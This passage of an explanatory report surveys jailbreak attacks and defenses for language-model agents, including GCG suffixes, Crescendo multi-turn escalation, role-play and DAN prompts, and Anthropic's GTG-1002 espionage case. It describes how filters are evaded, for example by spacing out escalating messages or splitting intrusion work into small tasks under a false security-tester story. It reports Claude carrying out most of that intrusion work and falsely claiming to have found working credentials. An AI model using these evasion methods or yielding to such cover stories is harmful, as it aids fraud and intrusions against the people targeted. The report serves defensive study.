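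In the last column, the attacker gets several tries at each request, and PaLM-2 also generated eight completions per prompt, so these figures are not comparable with single-try rates. Even the rates in the middle column were alarming in 2023. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, and the researchers suggest this may be why the suffixes transferred well to OpenAI's models.

Later results are much weaker. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested GCG directly on three open models, with GPT-4o judging the replies. The attack succeeded on 62.6% of requests with Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% with Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% with GPT-OSS-20B, the largest of the three. On requests for harmful code, the rate for GPT-OSS-20B was 12.3%. The paper concludes that larger models are harder to attack, but the three models also come from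 different companies with different safety training. The tests also used a reduced search to save computation, so an attacker who searched longer would probably exceed 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B.

Counting every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success inflated the attack's success rate, as it did in Nguyen and colleagues' translation tests. The inflated rate reached 93.3% for the smallest model. Older GCG results scored this way may overstate how well the attack works.

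Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr used GCG for prompt injection in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). They placed optimized text around an instruction in emails, files and other material an agent would read, and tested 80 combinations of user task and attack from AgentDojo. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the attacker's action. GCG succeeded in 23% to 24% of trials with Qwen3-4B. Text optimized on that model kept much of its effect on larger Qwen models, but succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at 7.7% for text optimized over many tasks.

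Gradients also mattered less than the original work suggested. On two of AgentDojo's four task suites, a version of GCG that proposed random replacements succeeded about as often as GCG itself (roughly 33% compared with 25%). TAP, a method in which one language model writes and revises readable instructions for another, succeeded about 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B and took less computing time. Against GPT-5, TAP succeeded in under 5% of trials, but at least one of four separate attempts worked on 30% of the task combinations.

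GPT-5 may still have effective suffixes. Hofer and colleagues did not have its weights, so they could only try suffixes taken from weaker models, and suffixes may transfer less well in that direction. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes from the more strongly safety-trained Llama 3.2 transferred better to Qwen than Qwen's did to Llama. The company that trains a model can search for suffixes on it directly, which tests the model's resistance much better than measuring transfer does.

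Anyone who runs an open model on his own computer has little need for GCG, because he can delete the model's refusal direction instead. Arditi and colleagues estimated that this costs under $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. GCG is more useful against an operator who runs an open model for other people. If the bank built its assistant on an open model, a customer couldn't edit the bank's copy, but he could download the same weights, search for a suffix at home and paste it into the chat.

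### Filtering out gibberish

GCG's strings usually look like gibberish, so an operator can check how predictable a prompt is before the model answers it. The standard measure is perplexity, which for a text of n tokens w₁ to wₙ is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity is 20. Fluent text scores low and random characters score very high.

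*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested this filter against attackers who knew about it. When the search also favored fluent text, nearly all the strings it produced passed a filter that averaged over the whole prompt. Only 20% passed a filter that checked the prompt in short windows, which keeps ordinary sentences from offsetting a patch of gibberish in the average. Giving fluency more weight made the attack ineffective. The result is respectable, although the tests used small models from 2023.

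Attackers responded with other methods that write readable prompts from the start. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens and poorly against one that produced readable text. TAP also beat GCG on Qwen3-4B, so an attacker may lose nothing by switching to readable prompts. Google adds that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. A bank's customers often paste in account numbers and payment references, so a strict filter would probably reject many of their messages.

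### Scrambling the prompt

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that randomly changing 10% of the characters in a suffix could cut its success rate to below 1% on Vicuna and Llama 2. The paper's defense exploits this fragility by making N copies of the whole prompt, changing some characters at random in each, and running the model on all of them. A checker decides which replies are jailbroken, and the user receives a reply that matches the majority verdict.

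If each altered copy defeats the attack with probability α, the chance that the defense succeeds is

Σ from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N of C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)^(N−t)

With ten copies and α at 80%, this is 99.4%. With α at 40%, it is 37%, slightly worse than with a single altered copy. Voting therefore greatly strengthens the defense when the changes usually break the attack, but can weaken it when the attack usually survives them.

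The formal guarantee assumes that a suffix fails whenever at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. Real attacks are unlikely to have such a sharp threshold, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) develops a probabilistic version. The attacker's simplest response is again to use readable text, which can stay persuasive despite a few typos, so α may be low. Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM resisted versions of GCG adapted to it and reduced the success of PAIR, an attack that writes readable prompts, but they claim near-zero success rates only for suffix attacks.

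SmoothLLM requires several model runs per request and reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary tasks. It also suits agents badly, because changing one digit in an account number can send a payment to the wrong account. *From Allies to Adversaries* (2024) tested SmoothLLM on an agent whose tool list included a malicious tool with an optimized description. In tests with a GPT model, the defense reduced how often the search for relevant tools returned the malicious one from 99% to 42%. When the search did return it, the model called it about as readily as before. The defense also made legitimate tools harder to find.

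### Training against the attack

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data so that the model learns to refuse them. In 2023, Robey and colleagues considered retraining a large model too expensive to be feasible. Generating the examples is also slow. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, a single GCG search against a small model took about an hour and a half on a high-end processor, and one covering many tasks took almost 22 hours.

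Methods that need less compute now adjust a small set of added weights instead. In *Snare* (2026), suffixes that worked on three families of ordinary models never worked on versions defended this way. But those suffixes came from searches on the undefended models. An attacker with access to the defended weights can run the search again, so a defense that only stops old suffixes may have moved the weak points rather than removed them. Nasr and colleagues ran new attacks of this kind on Circuit Breakers and other trained defenses.

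Zou and colleagues were pessimistic about defenses from the start because of the record in image recognition. Developers in that field almost never use the best defenses because these are slow, reduce ordinary accuracy and cover only narrowly defined attacks.

### Checking the answer

An output classifier can catch a GCG attack without detecting the suffix. GCG only makes a compliant opening more likely, so the answer that follows can be plainly harmful text, which a separate model may easily detect. The attacker then has to beat both models at once. He can ask for the answer in a disguised form that the classifier misses, or include the classifier in his search if he has access to it.

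Detectors that read the main model's internal activations could also let an operator check an answer partway through, after the suffix has already defeated the refusal. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), these activations distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer gets longer. The signal is weak in the answer's own words but strong when software inserts one of the markers that normally open the model's turn.

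### A suffix from the customer, and one in an invoice

If a suffix gets past all these defenses, the customer who typed it gets the same result as with any other jailbreak. He gets his fraudulent message and his payment for stolen card details, but not the higher transfer limit. AgentCap's policy engine doesn't run a language model, so a string that shifts a model's probabilities has no effect on it.

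Suppose instead that a dishonest plumber hides the string in his invoice, around an instruction. AgentCap blocks the call if the instruction is to pay another account or raise the transfer limit. But if the instruction is to tell the customer that his account is frozen and he must phone a certain number, AgentCap has nothing to check.

The plumber could also keep the same recipient and inflate the amount. The customer has typed the plumber's account number and asked the assistant to pay the attached bill, so the recipient passes the check. The sample banking rule does not protect the amount, so the engine would approve a payment of ten times the real price. The bank could protect the amount too, but then customers would have to type it themselves for every bill.

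AgentCap lowers an agent's trust score after every denial, which limits how often a jailbreaking customer can retry but could also penalize an honest one. With the default settings, the score starts at 0.8 and one denial reduces it to 0.56. The sample rule for sending money requires 0.8, and each normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap between the current score and 1, so recovery would take about 80 normal outcomes. If a bank used that rule with those defaults, a single planted instruction that AgentCap correctly blocked could leave an honest customer unable to pay anyone through the assistant. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 trust settings, and the legitimate request in each trial went through, so a lower threshold for payments would probably avoid this problem, but it would also give an attacker more tries.

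## Crescendo: gradual persuasion and filters that read one message at a time

In a Crescendo attack, described in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), the attacker opens with a harmless question near the forbidden subject. Each later message asks for slightly more, usually by pointing to something the model has just written. A gibberish filter catches many GCG suffixes, and a moderation filter catches many openly harmful requests, but a Crescendo attack may contain neither, because the attacker writes ordinary sentences and never states the whole request in one message.

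Suppose a bank forbids its assistant to recommend investments to individual customers, because the bank has no license to give that advice. A customer asks which fund to buy, and the assistant refuses. He then asks what a fund is, what the main kinds are, and what a person saving for retirement might think about each. The assistant replies with a list. He asks it to say more about the second item, to turn that into a monthly plan, and to fit the plan to his salary. He now has a personal recommendation, although he did not directly ask for one again.

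Russinovich and his coauthors, all at Microsoft, compare this to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. The attacker needs only ordinary access to the chat. If the model refuses, the attacker can edit the last message and try other wording, which the researchers call backtracking, and the refused version disappears from the conversation.

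### Why the earlier turns matter

The researchers tested how earlier turns affected Llama 2-70B by trying to get it to write a paragraph containing a particular swear word, a mild goal. The full conversation asked for background on swearing, then background on the word, then a paragraph using "it". The model usually began refusals with "I" and compliant replies with "Sure", so the researchers used the probabilities of those two openings to estimate how often it would comply.

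| Requests made, in order | Estimated compliance with the last one |
| --- | --- |
| Background on the word | 36.2% |
| Background on swearing, background on the word | 99.99% |
| Background on the word, paragraph using "it" | 17.3% |
| All three | 99.9% |
| All three, but the last request names the word | under 1% |

The requests in the last two rows are for the same paragraph and follow the same conversation. Naming the word was enough to make the model refuse again, so it seems to have reacted mainly to explicit wording in the newest message.

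In another test, the researchers restored the model's previous answer one sentence at a time. The probability of compliance rose as more of the answer came back, except when a sentence mentioned that the word was controversial. When they deleted the most influential sentence, the probability still climbed to about 100%. This suggests that compliance came from a gradual build-up of context, not from a single trigger phrase that a filter could look for. However, the experiment was small and used one old model and a mostly harmless task.

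### Results in 2024

To test Crescendo at scale, Russinovich and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the attacker's messages. GPT-4 also judged whether each reply did what the attacker wanted, and a second GPT-4 check corrected some of the judge's errors. They ran ten conversations for each of 50 harmful requests and counted a conversation as a success if at least one reply passed.

On average, 56.2% of conversations succeeded with GPT-4 and 82.6% with Gemini Pro. PAIR, the best of the four rival methods on GPT-4, averaged 40.0% there. The attacker had ten conversations per request and could rephrase within each. At least one conversation succeeded for 98% of requests with GPT-4 and for every request with Gemini Pro, but these rates reflect a patient attacker more than a casual one. The shortest successful conversations usually had fewer than five turns.

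The researchers also ran the attack by hand on public chat services, and it worked on nearly every task they tried. On two of ten tasks in Google's Gemini service, the model wrote the forbidden text, but the text triggered an output filter. Two other defenses, which wrapped each user message in a reminder to behave ethically, were less effective. They made the attack harder on some of the hardest tasks but barely affected requests for political misinformation.

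These rates are out of date because the companies have replaced all of those models. The gap in success rates between single-prompt attacks and conversations lasted longer. Circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text, had held a range of unfamiliar single-prompt attacks to an average success rate of 3.8%. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that Crescendo got past the same defense. The automatic scores in that study sometimes differed from the researchers' judgments of what counted as a success, so the researchers carried out five of the attacks by hand to check. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites similar results, with people attacking by hand succeeding over 70% of the time against defenses that had held single-prompt attacks to single-digit success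 rates.

### Scoring one message at a time

Many operators run a moderation model alongside the main one. OpenAI offers one for free, described in its *Moderation* guide. The operator sends a text or image and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, including hate, violence and advice on committing illegal acts. A higher score means higher confidence that the material belongs in the category. A separate yes-or-no flag marks content the model classifies as potentially harmful. The operator decides how to use these results, and the simplest policy is to block any message that scores above a threshold.

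An operator can also run its own scorer. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced one built on Llama 2-7B. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks through Chain of Thought* (2024), Llama Guard classifies the user's prompt and the model's response separately, and an operator can change its list of forbidden subjects by rewriting its instructions, without retraining it.

These scores are imperfect even for a single message. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) measures accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong in the category, and recall is the share of the category's items that are flagged. A perfect model would score 1. OpenAI's scored 0.950 for sexual content, 0.747 for advice on illegal acts and 0.637 for threatening harassment. These scores depend partly on how common each category was in the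 test data, so they are only a rough guide to which subjects are hardest to classify. None of the 13 categories covers misinformation, which was among the easiest content to obtain with Crescendo.

A better scorer would still have trouble with the customer who wants investment advice. Suppose the bank blocks any message that scores 0.5 or more for breaking its rule on recommendations. The scores here are invented.

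| Message | What the customer asks | Score of the message alone | Running total with decay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | What a fund is | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | What the main kinds are | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 3 | What a person saving for retirement might think about each | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 4 | To say more about the second one | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 5 | To turn that into a monthly plan | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 6 | To fit it to his salary | 0.30 | 0.75 |

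Every message passes, since the highest score is 0.30. Averaging the scores doesn't help, because an average can never be higher than the highest score in it. The average here is 0.175, and whenever six messages pass separately, their average will pass too. *Cognitive Firewall* cites an analysis that rejects averaging for multi-turn attacks as insufficient by construction.

The bank could add the scores instead. The six messages come to 1.05, well over the limit. But a harmless conversation in which every message scores 0.05 would also go over, at the eleventh message. The last column of the table avoids this by letting old scores fade. If r is the score of the newest message, the total S changes at each turn by

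S_new = 0.8 × S_old + r

The harmless conversation now levels off at 0.25 however long it lasts, while the customer crosses the limit at his fifth message. THRD, one of the defenses that *Cognitive Firewall* reviews, uses a similar time-decayed score, but it also evaluates the model's response. The customer can exploit the fading by putting three unrelated messages that score zero between consecutive steps. His total then peaks at 0.44, below the limit, and he gets his plan.

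### Scoring the conversation

This arithmetic assumes that each message has a risk of its own. "Fit it to my salary" has almost none when scored alone, because "it" is undefined. A scorer that reads all six messages and the model's replies together can detect that the customer is about to receive a personal recommendation, and might rate the last request at 0.8.

*How Microsoft discovers and mitigates evolving attacks against AI guardrails* (2024) reports that Microsoft's standard prompt filter couldn't detect the intent behind a Crescendo attack, because no single prompt was a threat. Microsoft's engineers then gave the existing detectors the whole prior conversation, which significantly reduced the attack's effectiveness even though they hadn't improved the detectors themselves. This is the most direct evidence that the missing context was a large part of the problem, but Microsoft gives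 no figures for the reduction or for false alarms.

Microsoft also added a separate detection model trained on examples of attacks. *Cognitive Firewall* describes two later systems. Temporal Context Awareness rescores the whole conversation at each turn, while TurnGate reads the history and the reply the model is about to give, and tries to block the earliest turn that would enable harm.

Reading everything again takes computation. If all exchanges are the same length, a scorer that reads only the newest one will have read 40 exchanges by the end of a 40-exchange conversation. A scorer that starts from the beginning each time will have read

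1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820

or about 20 times as much. Software can save some of this work by storing intermediate results, but the user may still notice a delay before each reply. Output scoring adds another delay. OpenAI returns its moderation scores only after the main model has finished the reply. An operator that normally shows text as the model writes it must either hold the reply back or let the user read it before the verdict.

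A long conversation may also exceed the amount of text the scorer can take in. The operator then has to cut or summarize the early messages, which may be needed to understand the later ones. Russinovich and colleagues ran into a similar limit with one of the reminder-based defenses they tested, which made the model write out its reasoning at every turn. They couldn't extend that test to 30 rounds because the text would no longer fit into GPT-4.

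False alarms are probably the most serious drawback. An honest customer who wants to understand funds may ask the first five questions in exactly that order. OpenAI also warns that a refusal may trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, and a conversation-level scorer would process that refusal again at every later turn. Because attacks are rare, even a scorer with a low error rate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and the scorer catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 honest customers. OpenAI recommends treating its scores as signals for the operator's policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

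When an attacker backtracks by editing a refused message, the refusal disappears from the conversation, so even a scorer that reads the whole current conversation can't detect it. The operator could keep the deleted messages on its server and count them. This might help most with the requests that models resist most strongly. When Russinovich and colleagues tested the attack on GPT-4 without backtracking, it still always produced an article about a politician's health, but it had trouble producing an extremist manifesto. Reviews of whole accounts can use the same records across many conversations.

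### Cisco's tests of 15 closed models

In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 much newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They used 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, and calculated the success rate for each type as the share that achieved the attacker's objective.

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
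| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Claude (five models) | 2.19% to 3.64% | 11.16% to 16.20% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

An operator that chose a model by its resistance to single prompts would have rejected Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models. The operator might also have wrongly treated GPT-5.4 and the Claude models as equals because their single-prompt rates are close.

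The Nova results also show why the two columns don't isolate the effect of a longer conversation. An extra turn shouldn't make an attacker worse off, since he could stop after the first. But the two sets of tests used different attacks, and the single-prompt set included many that Cisco's team had chosen because they often worked. The Nova models may be especially weak against some of those. Conley and Chang describe their study as comparative, not causal.

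Cisco's report shows that the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok fell by 44.83 percentage points with reasoning mode on. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports this correctly, but Infosecurity Magazine reported that Grok became much more vulnerable. The result comes from a single model in two configurations, so it's weak evidence that reasoning protects models in general. Still, an operator who chooses this setting for speed or price could roughly halve or double their exposure to multi-turn attacks.

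Conley and Chang sorted the multi-turn attacks into five families. Crescendo-style escalation had the lowest success rate across all the models, at 20.04%, and role-play had the highest, at 29.89%. Success rates varied far more between models, with the most and least vulnerable at least 79 percentage points apart within every family.

The attacks were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't indicate how often real users get harmful answers. The tests also left out the system prompts and filters that a finished product would have. Cisco, which sells such filters, argues in its summary of the study that protection has to move outside the model, and names its own product, Cisco AI Defense. The measurements support the claim that the models alone are not enough, but Conley and Chang didn't test how much a filter would improve them. Chang told Help Net Security that guardrails reduce the risk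 without eliminating it.

### What a session log records

AgentCap keeps track of each session, including the tokens an agent holds and the requests the engine has denied, but this record may not reveal a gradual attack. Suppose the customer's six messages lead the assistant to make one tool call, which reads his balance so that the assistant can fit the plan to his means. The log then contains one permitted read and no denials, so the agent's trust score doesn't fall. A customer who only asked for his balance would leave the same record.

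The log helps when the escalation happens in the agent's actions. AgentCap's exclusion groups can stop an agent from collecting a forbidden combination of permissions, even if each request looked harmless. But Crescendo gradually changes what the model will write through the conversation, which the engine doesn't read.

Microsoft drew a similar line in 2024, writing that Crescendo defeated content filtering but did not directly threaten other users' privacy or the security of the system. That is less reassuring for an agent, because enough conversation may lead its model to attempt an action. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for payment agents, counts the unauthorized transfers that an agent carries out. At its middle difficulty levels, with the model as the only safeguard, 10 of about 36,600 single-turn attempts moved money, compared with 130 of about 34,900 multi-turn attempts. But 112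 of those 130 used one technique, forged receipts. Excluding that technique, 9 single-turn and 18 multi-turn attempts succeeded. The benchmark covers only payments, and its results can't be compared with rates for harmful text, but they suggest that a large average advantage for multi-turn attacks can come from a single technique.

OpenAI's moderation model also scores the arguments of a tool call when they appear in the conversation. But a payment call's arguments are an account number and an amount, and neither looks harmful even if the money is for stolen card details.

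The bank could connect the two controls so that an alarm from a conversation-level scorer lowers the agent's trust score, and the policy engine then refuses to issue payment tokens. The engine would still follow a fixed rule, but one of its inputs would be a learned model's estimate, so the scorer's false alarms would block legitimate payments. The investment plan is only text, so it would still reach the customer unless a classifier that reads the reply in context blocked it.

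## Role-play: the espionage campaign that posed as security testing

The customer who spread his request for investment advice over six messages could instead have asked openly and lied about who was asking or answering. In a role-play jailbreak, the user gives the model a character to play, such as a crooked adviser in a novel, or claims to be someone else, such as a compliance officer testing the assistant.

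Role-play doesn't make a harmful answer safer, since a fraud script works just as well when it is written as a fictional character's dialogue. A claimed profession is harder to dismiss, because the request may be acceptable if the claim is true. Companies pay security testers to break into their systems, and those testers need much the same help as a criminal would. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had posed as security testers to run an espionage campaign through Claude.

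### Why a role can change the answer

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training, one of which it calls competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that puts the first two aims in conflict with the third.

DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", was a family of jailbreak prompts that told ChatGPT in detail how to play a character with no rules, and to open its replies with the character's name. An instruction to play a character is harmless, and training penalizes a model for refusing harmless instructions. Once the reply has opened in the character's voice, the model is unlikely to continue with a refusal. GCG's suffixes exploit the same weakness.

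The other weakness is mismatched generalization. A model's original training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training, so the model has abilities that safety training didn't cover. Wei and colleagues give the example of Base64, a standard way to encode text as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 had learned to read it, but its safety training probably included few encoded requests, if any.

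The researchers tested 32 harmful requests, taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, and labeled the replies by hand. They counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate.

| Model | Request alone | Persona prompt (AIM) | Base64 | At least one of 28 attacks works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 97% | 3% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 3% | 75% | 34% | 100% |
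| Claude v1.3 | 0% | 0% | 38% | 100% |

GPT-4 resisted the persona better than GPT-3.5 Turbo but was more vulnerable to the encoding, which the weaker model mostly couldn't read. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role-play, and the persona prompt never worked on it. But Claude also refused a harmless question placed in the same prompt, which suggests it had learned to reject the prompt itself. Another persona prompt, which also asked for a rant, still worked on Claude for 9% of requests.

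Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger won't resolve competing objectives, because RLHF penalizes a model for moving too far from its original probabilities. They could test this only indirectly because they couldn't see inside the commercial models. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two weaknesses as a prominent hypothesis and the causes of jailbreaks as not well enough understood.

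*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies framings such as "for research" as competing objectives. That makes sense for a request the model should refuse no matter who asks, but it's less convincing when the claim, if true, would justify the request. A model that helps a real tester scan a client's network is doing what its developer wants, and someone who is lying about being a tester can send the same message.

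Two people who send the model the same text have the same odds of getting help. Suppose 1,000 users claim to be testing a client's network and 990 of them are honest. A model that helps 90% of the time helps 891 honest users and 9 liars. If it helps 10% of the time, it helps 99 honest users and 1 liar. The ratio of honest users to liars is 99 to 1 in both cases, and more training on that text can't improve it.

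### The history of "Do Anything Now"

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreak prompts, from 803 user accounts. Most accounts shared only one, but 28 kept producing jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days. The original DAN prompt and its close variants circulated for 276 days, from January to October 2023.

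People shared the prompts for that long, but the prompts didn't necessarily work all that time. To test this, the researchers took 55 prompts from the 11 largest groups of similar prompts and tried them with 390 forbidden questions on three versions of GPT-3.5. They counted a response as a success only if it answered the question. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version.

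These averages are hard to interpret because the questions included requests for legal and financial advice, and the March version answered 41.0% of all questions without any jailbreak. The effect of the prompts is clearer for questions about illegal activity, where they raised the success rate from 5.3% to 51.7%.

The November version also refused to answer 1 + 1 when the question was placed inside one of the prompts that no longer worked. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against known jailbreaks. If so, the safeguard relied too heavily on their exact wording. Random typos in 10% of the words raised the average success rate from 10.3% to 27.9%, and the rate for the most effective prompt from 47.7% to 85.7%.

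A broader filter on role-play would probably block many people who only wanted to play, because most of the jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and stories. Role-play remains effective against newer models. In Cisco's 2026 tests, it had the highest success rate of the five families of multi-turn attacks.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

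The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and connected it to security tools, most of them open source, through the same protocol that AgentCap's wrapper uses. After a human operator entered a target, the framework divided the attack into small technical tasks, assigned them to separate Claude agents and combined the results from many sessions. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the agents didn't receive the wider context.

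The operators still had to get past Claude's safety training, and they did so by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and presenting the work as defensive testing. According to the shorter announcement that Anthropic published with the report, they told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. Splitting up the work would have made either lie easier to maintain. Scanning one server is routine in security testing, but a model that could see the whole operation, including the sorting of stolen data by intelligence value, would have had more reason for suspicion.

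Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The human operators chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to exploitation, using stolen credentials and deciding which data to take. Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. At the peak, Claude made several requests per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected the error the next day.

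Claude also claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

The campaign's sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect it. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated its extent, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect attacks earlier. The report doesn't give a start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't tell how long the attackers had been working before Anthropic noticed.

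### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Almost everything the public knows about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) took its description of the campaign from Anthropic's report when it wrote to ask the company to testify at a hearing that December.

The most common complaint was that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that other organizations can look for in their own records. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, notes that without them, defenders can't tell whether they were victims too. A security consultant quoted by The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, responded in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still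 required a ton of human work* that the company had shared indicators privately with organizations it has information-sharing agreements with. That may have helped those organizations, but the public still can't use the indicators to check the account.

Other critics questioned how much the model had contributed. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the techniques were all off the shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools.

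Anthropic bases the 80% to 90% figure on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, so it measures who carried out the operations, not how difficult they were or whether an ordinary script could have done them. It therefore doesn't settle Easterly's question. It also reflects little of the work of preparing the attack. Klein told CyberScoop that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part. His estimate that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI is more useful, though it is also Anthropic's own judgment.

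In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, says he refuses to believe that attackers can make models "jump through hoops that nobody else can". Murray asked Claude Code for a hacking program while writing his article, and it refused. But he asked openly, while GTG-1002 used a cover story and asked for small pieces of the work. Murray notes that people have used role-play to get around refusals since the first days of ChatGPT, so the attackers may not have needed any special skill at persuasion.

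Anthropic's claim that a simple lie worked is more credible than its claim about how autonomous the campaign was. The lie's success reflects badly on Claude's safety training, so the company had little reason to invent it. A high autonomy figure, however, also makes its product look capable.

### Who controls the authorization layer

In the earlier examples, the bank operated the assistant and wrote its policy, so it could restrict a customer who had jailbroken the model. GTG-1002 was both operator and user. It wrote the framework, ran the tool servers and decided what the agents were allowed to do.

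If the attackers had installed AgentCap, they would also have written its policy. They could have permitted scanning and data theft, listed suitable intents and marked their own target list as trusted. The policy engine would then have signed valid tokens for the attack. AgentCap might even have helped them, because its provenance check could have stopped a victim from redirecting Claude with instructions planted in a document.

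Human approval has the same limitation. Kumari recommends it for sensitive actions by agents, but in the GTG-1002 campaign the people approving such actions were the attackers.

The victims' access controls still mattered, and the attackers had no authority over them. Anthropic describes Claude collecting credentials inside victims' networks and testing which systems each one opened. A stolen password that works everywhere for months is much more useful to an intruder than one that, like an AgentCap token, expires after 30 seconds and permits one action by one agent. Most of the roughly 30 targets apparently escaped. Good access controls may be part of the reason, and so may Claude's false reports, but Anthropic doesn't explain why those attempts failed.

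Anthropic couldn't change the victims' permissions or rely on the attackers' policy. The model could refuse requests, but the cover story defeated that defense. Anthropic also had classifiers, but they had to judge tasks that looked legitimate individually. It could also review the accounts.

### Reviewing the whole account

A classifier that reads an entire conversation can catch a Crescendo attack, but GTG-1002 split its work across many agents and sessions. One conversation might contain a server scan and another a database analysis, with nothing to connect them. Account-level review can combine these records and look for patterns, such as one customer probing many unrelated organizations faster than any person could.

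Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop during a Chinese holiday. Anthropic used this timing as minor supporting evidence for attributing the campaign to China.

A busy security firm may produce a similar record, since it also scans many organizations, tests passwords and automates its work. Reviewers therefore need to investigate before closing an account, which takes time. They also have to connect accounts that belong to the same group. GTG-1002 used several accounts, and Anthropic banned them as it found them, so any it hadn't yet found could presumably have kept working.

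Anthropic later reviewed 832 accounts that it had banned for violating its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found them through automated safeguards and staff investigations, and it used the results of the review to update its classifiers, which act faster than a review can. But the review covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it can't show what share of attackers the company misses.

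Banning GTG-1002's accounts didn't stop the method from spreading. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of attacker the company investigated now uses it, from state services to lone individuals. Publicly available frameworks now provide much of the software that GTG-1002 had to build for itself. An attacker can also switch to an open model on his own computers, where the developer has no account to review. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected a state-sponsored group to build something in-house, and speculated that the hackers wanted to be seen.

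### What it would take to verify a role

A credential is evidence issued by someone other than the claimant that the recipient can check. AgentCap's signed tokens qualify, but a sentence in a prompt doesn't, however professional it sounds, because anyone can type it.

To verify a security tester's claim properly, a developer would need to establish that:

- the person using the account is who he says he is;
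- a real security firm employs him and takes responsibility for his work;
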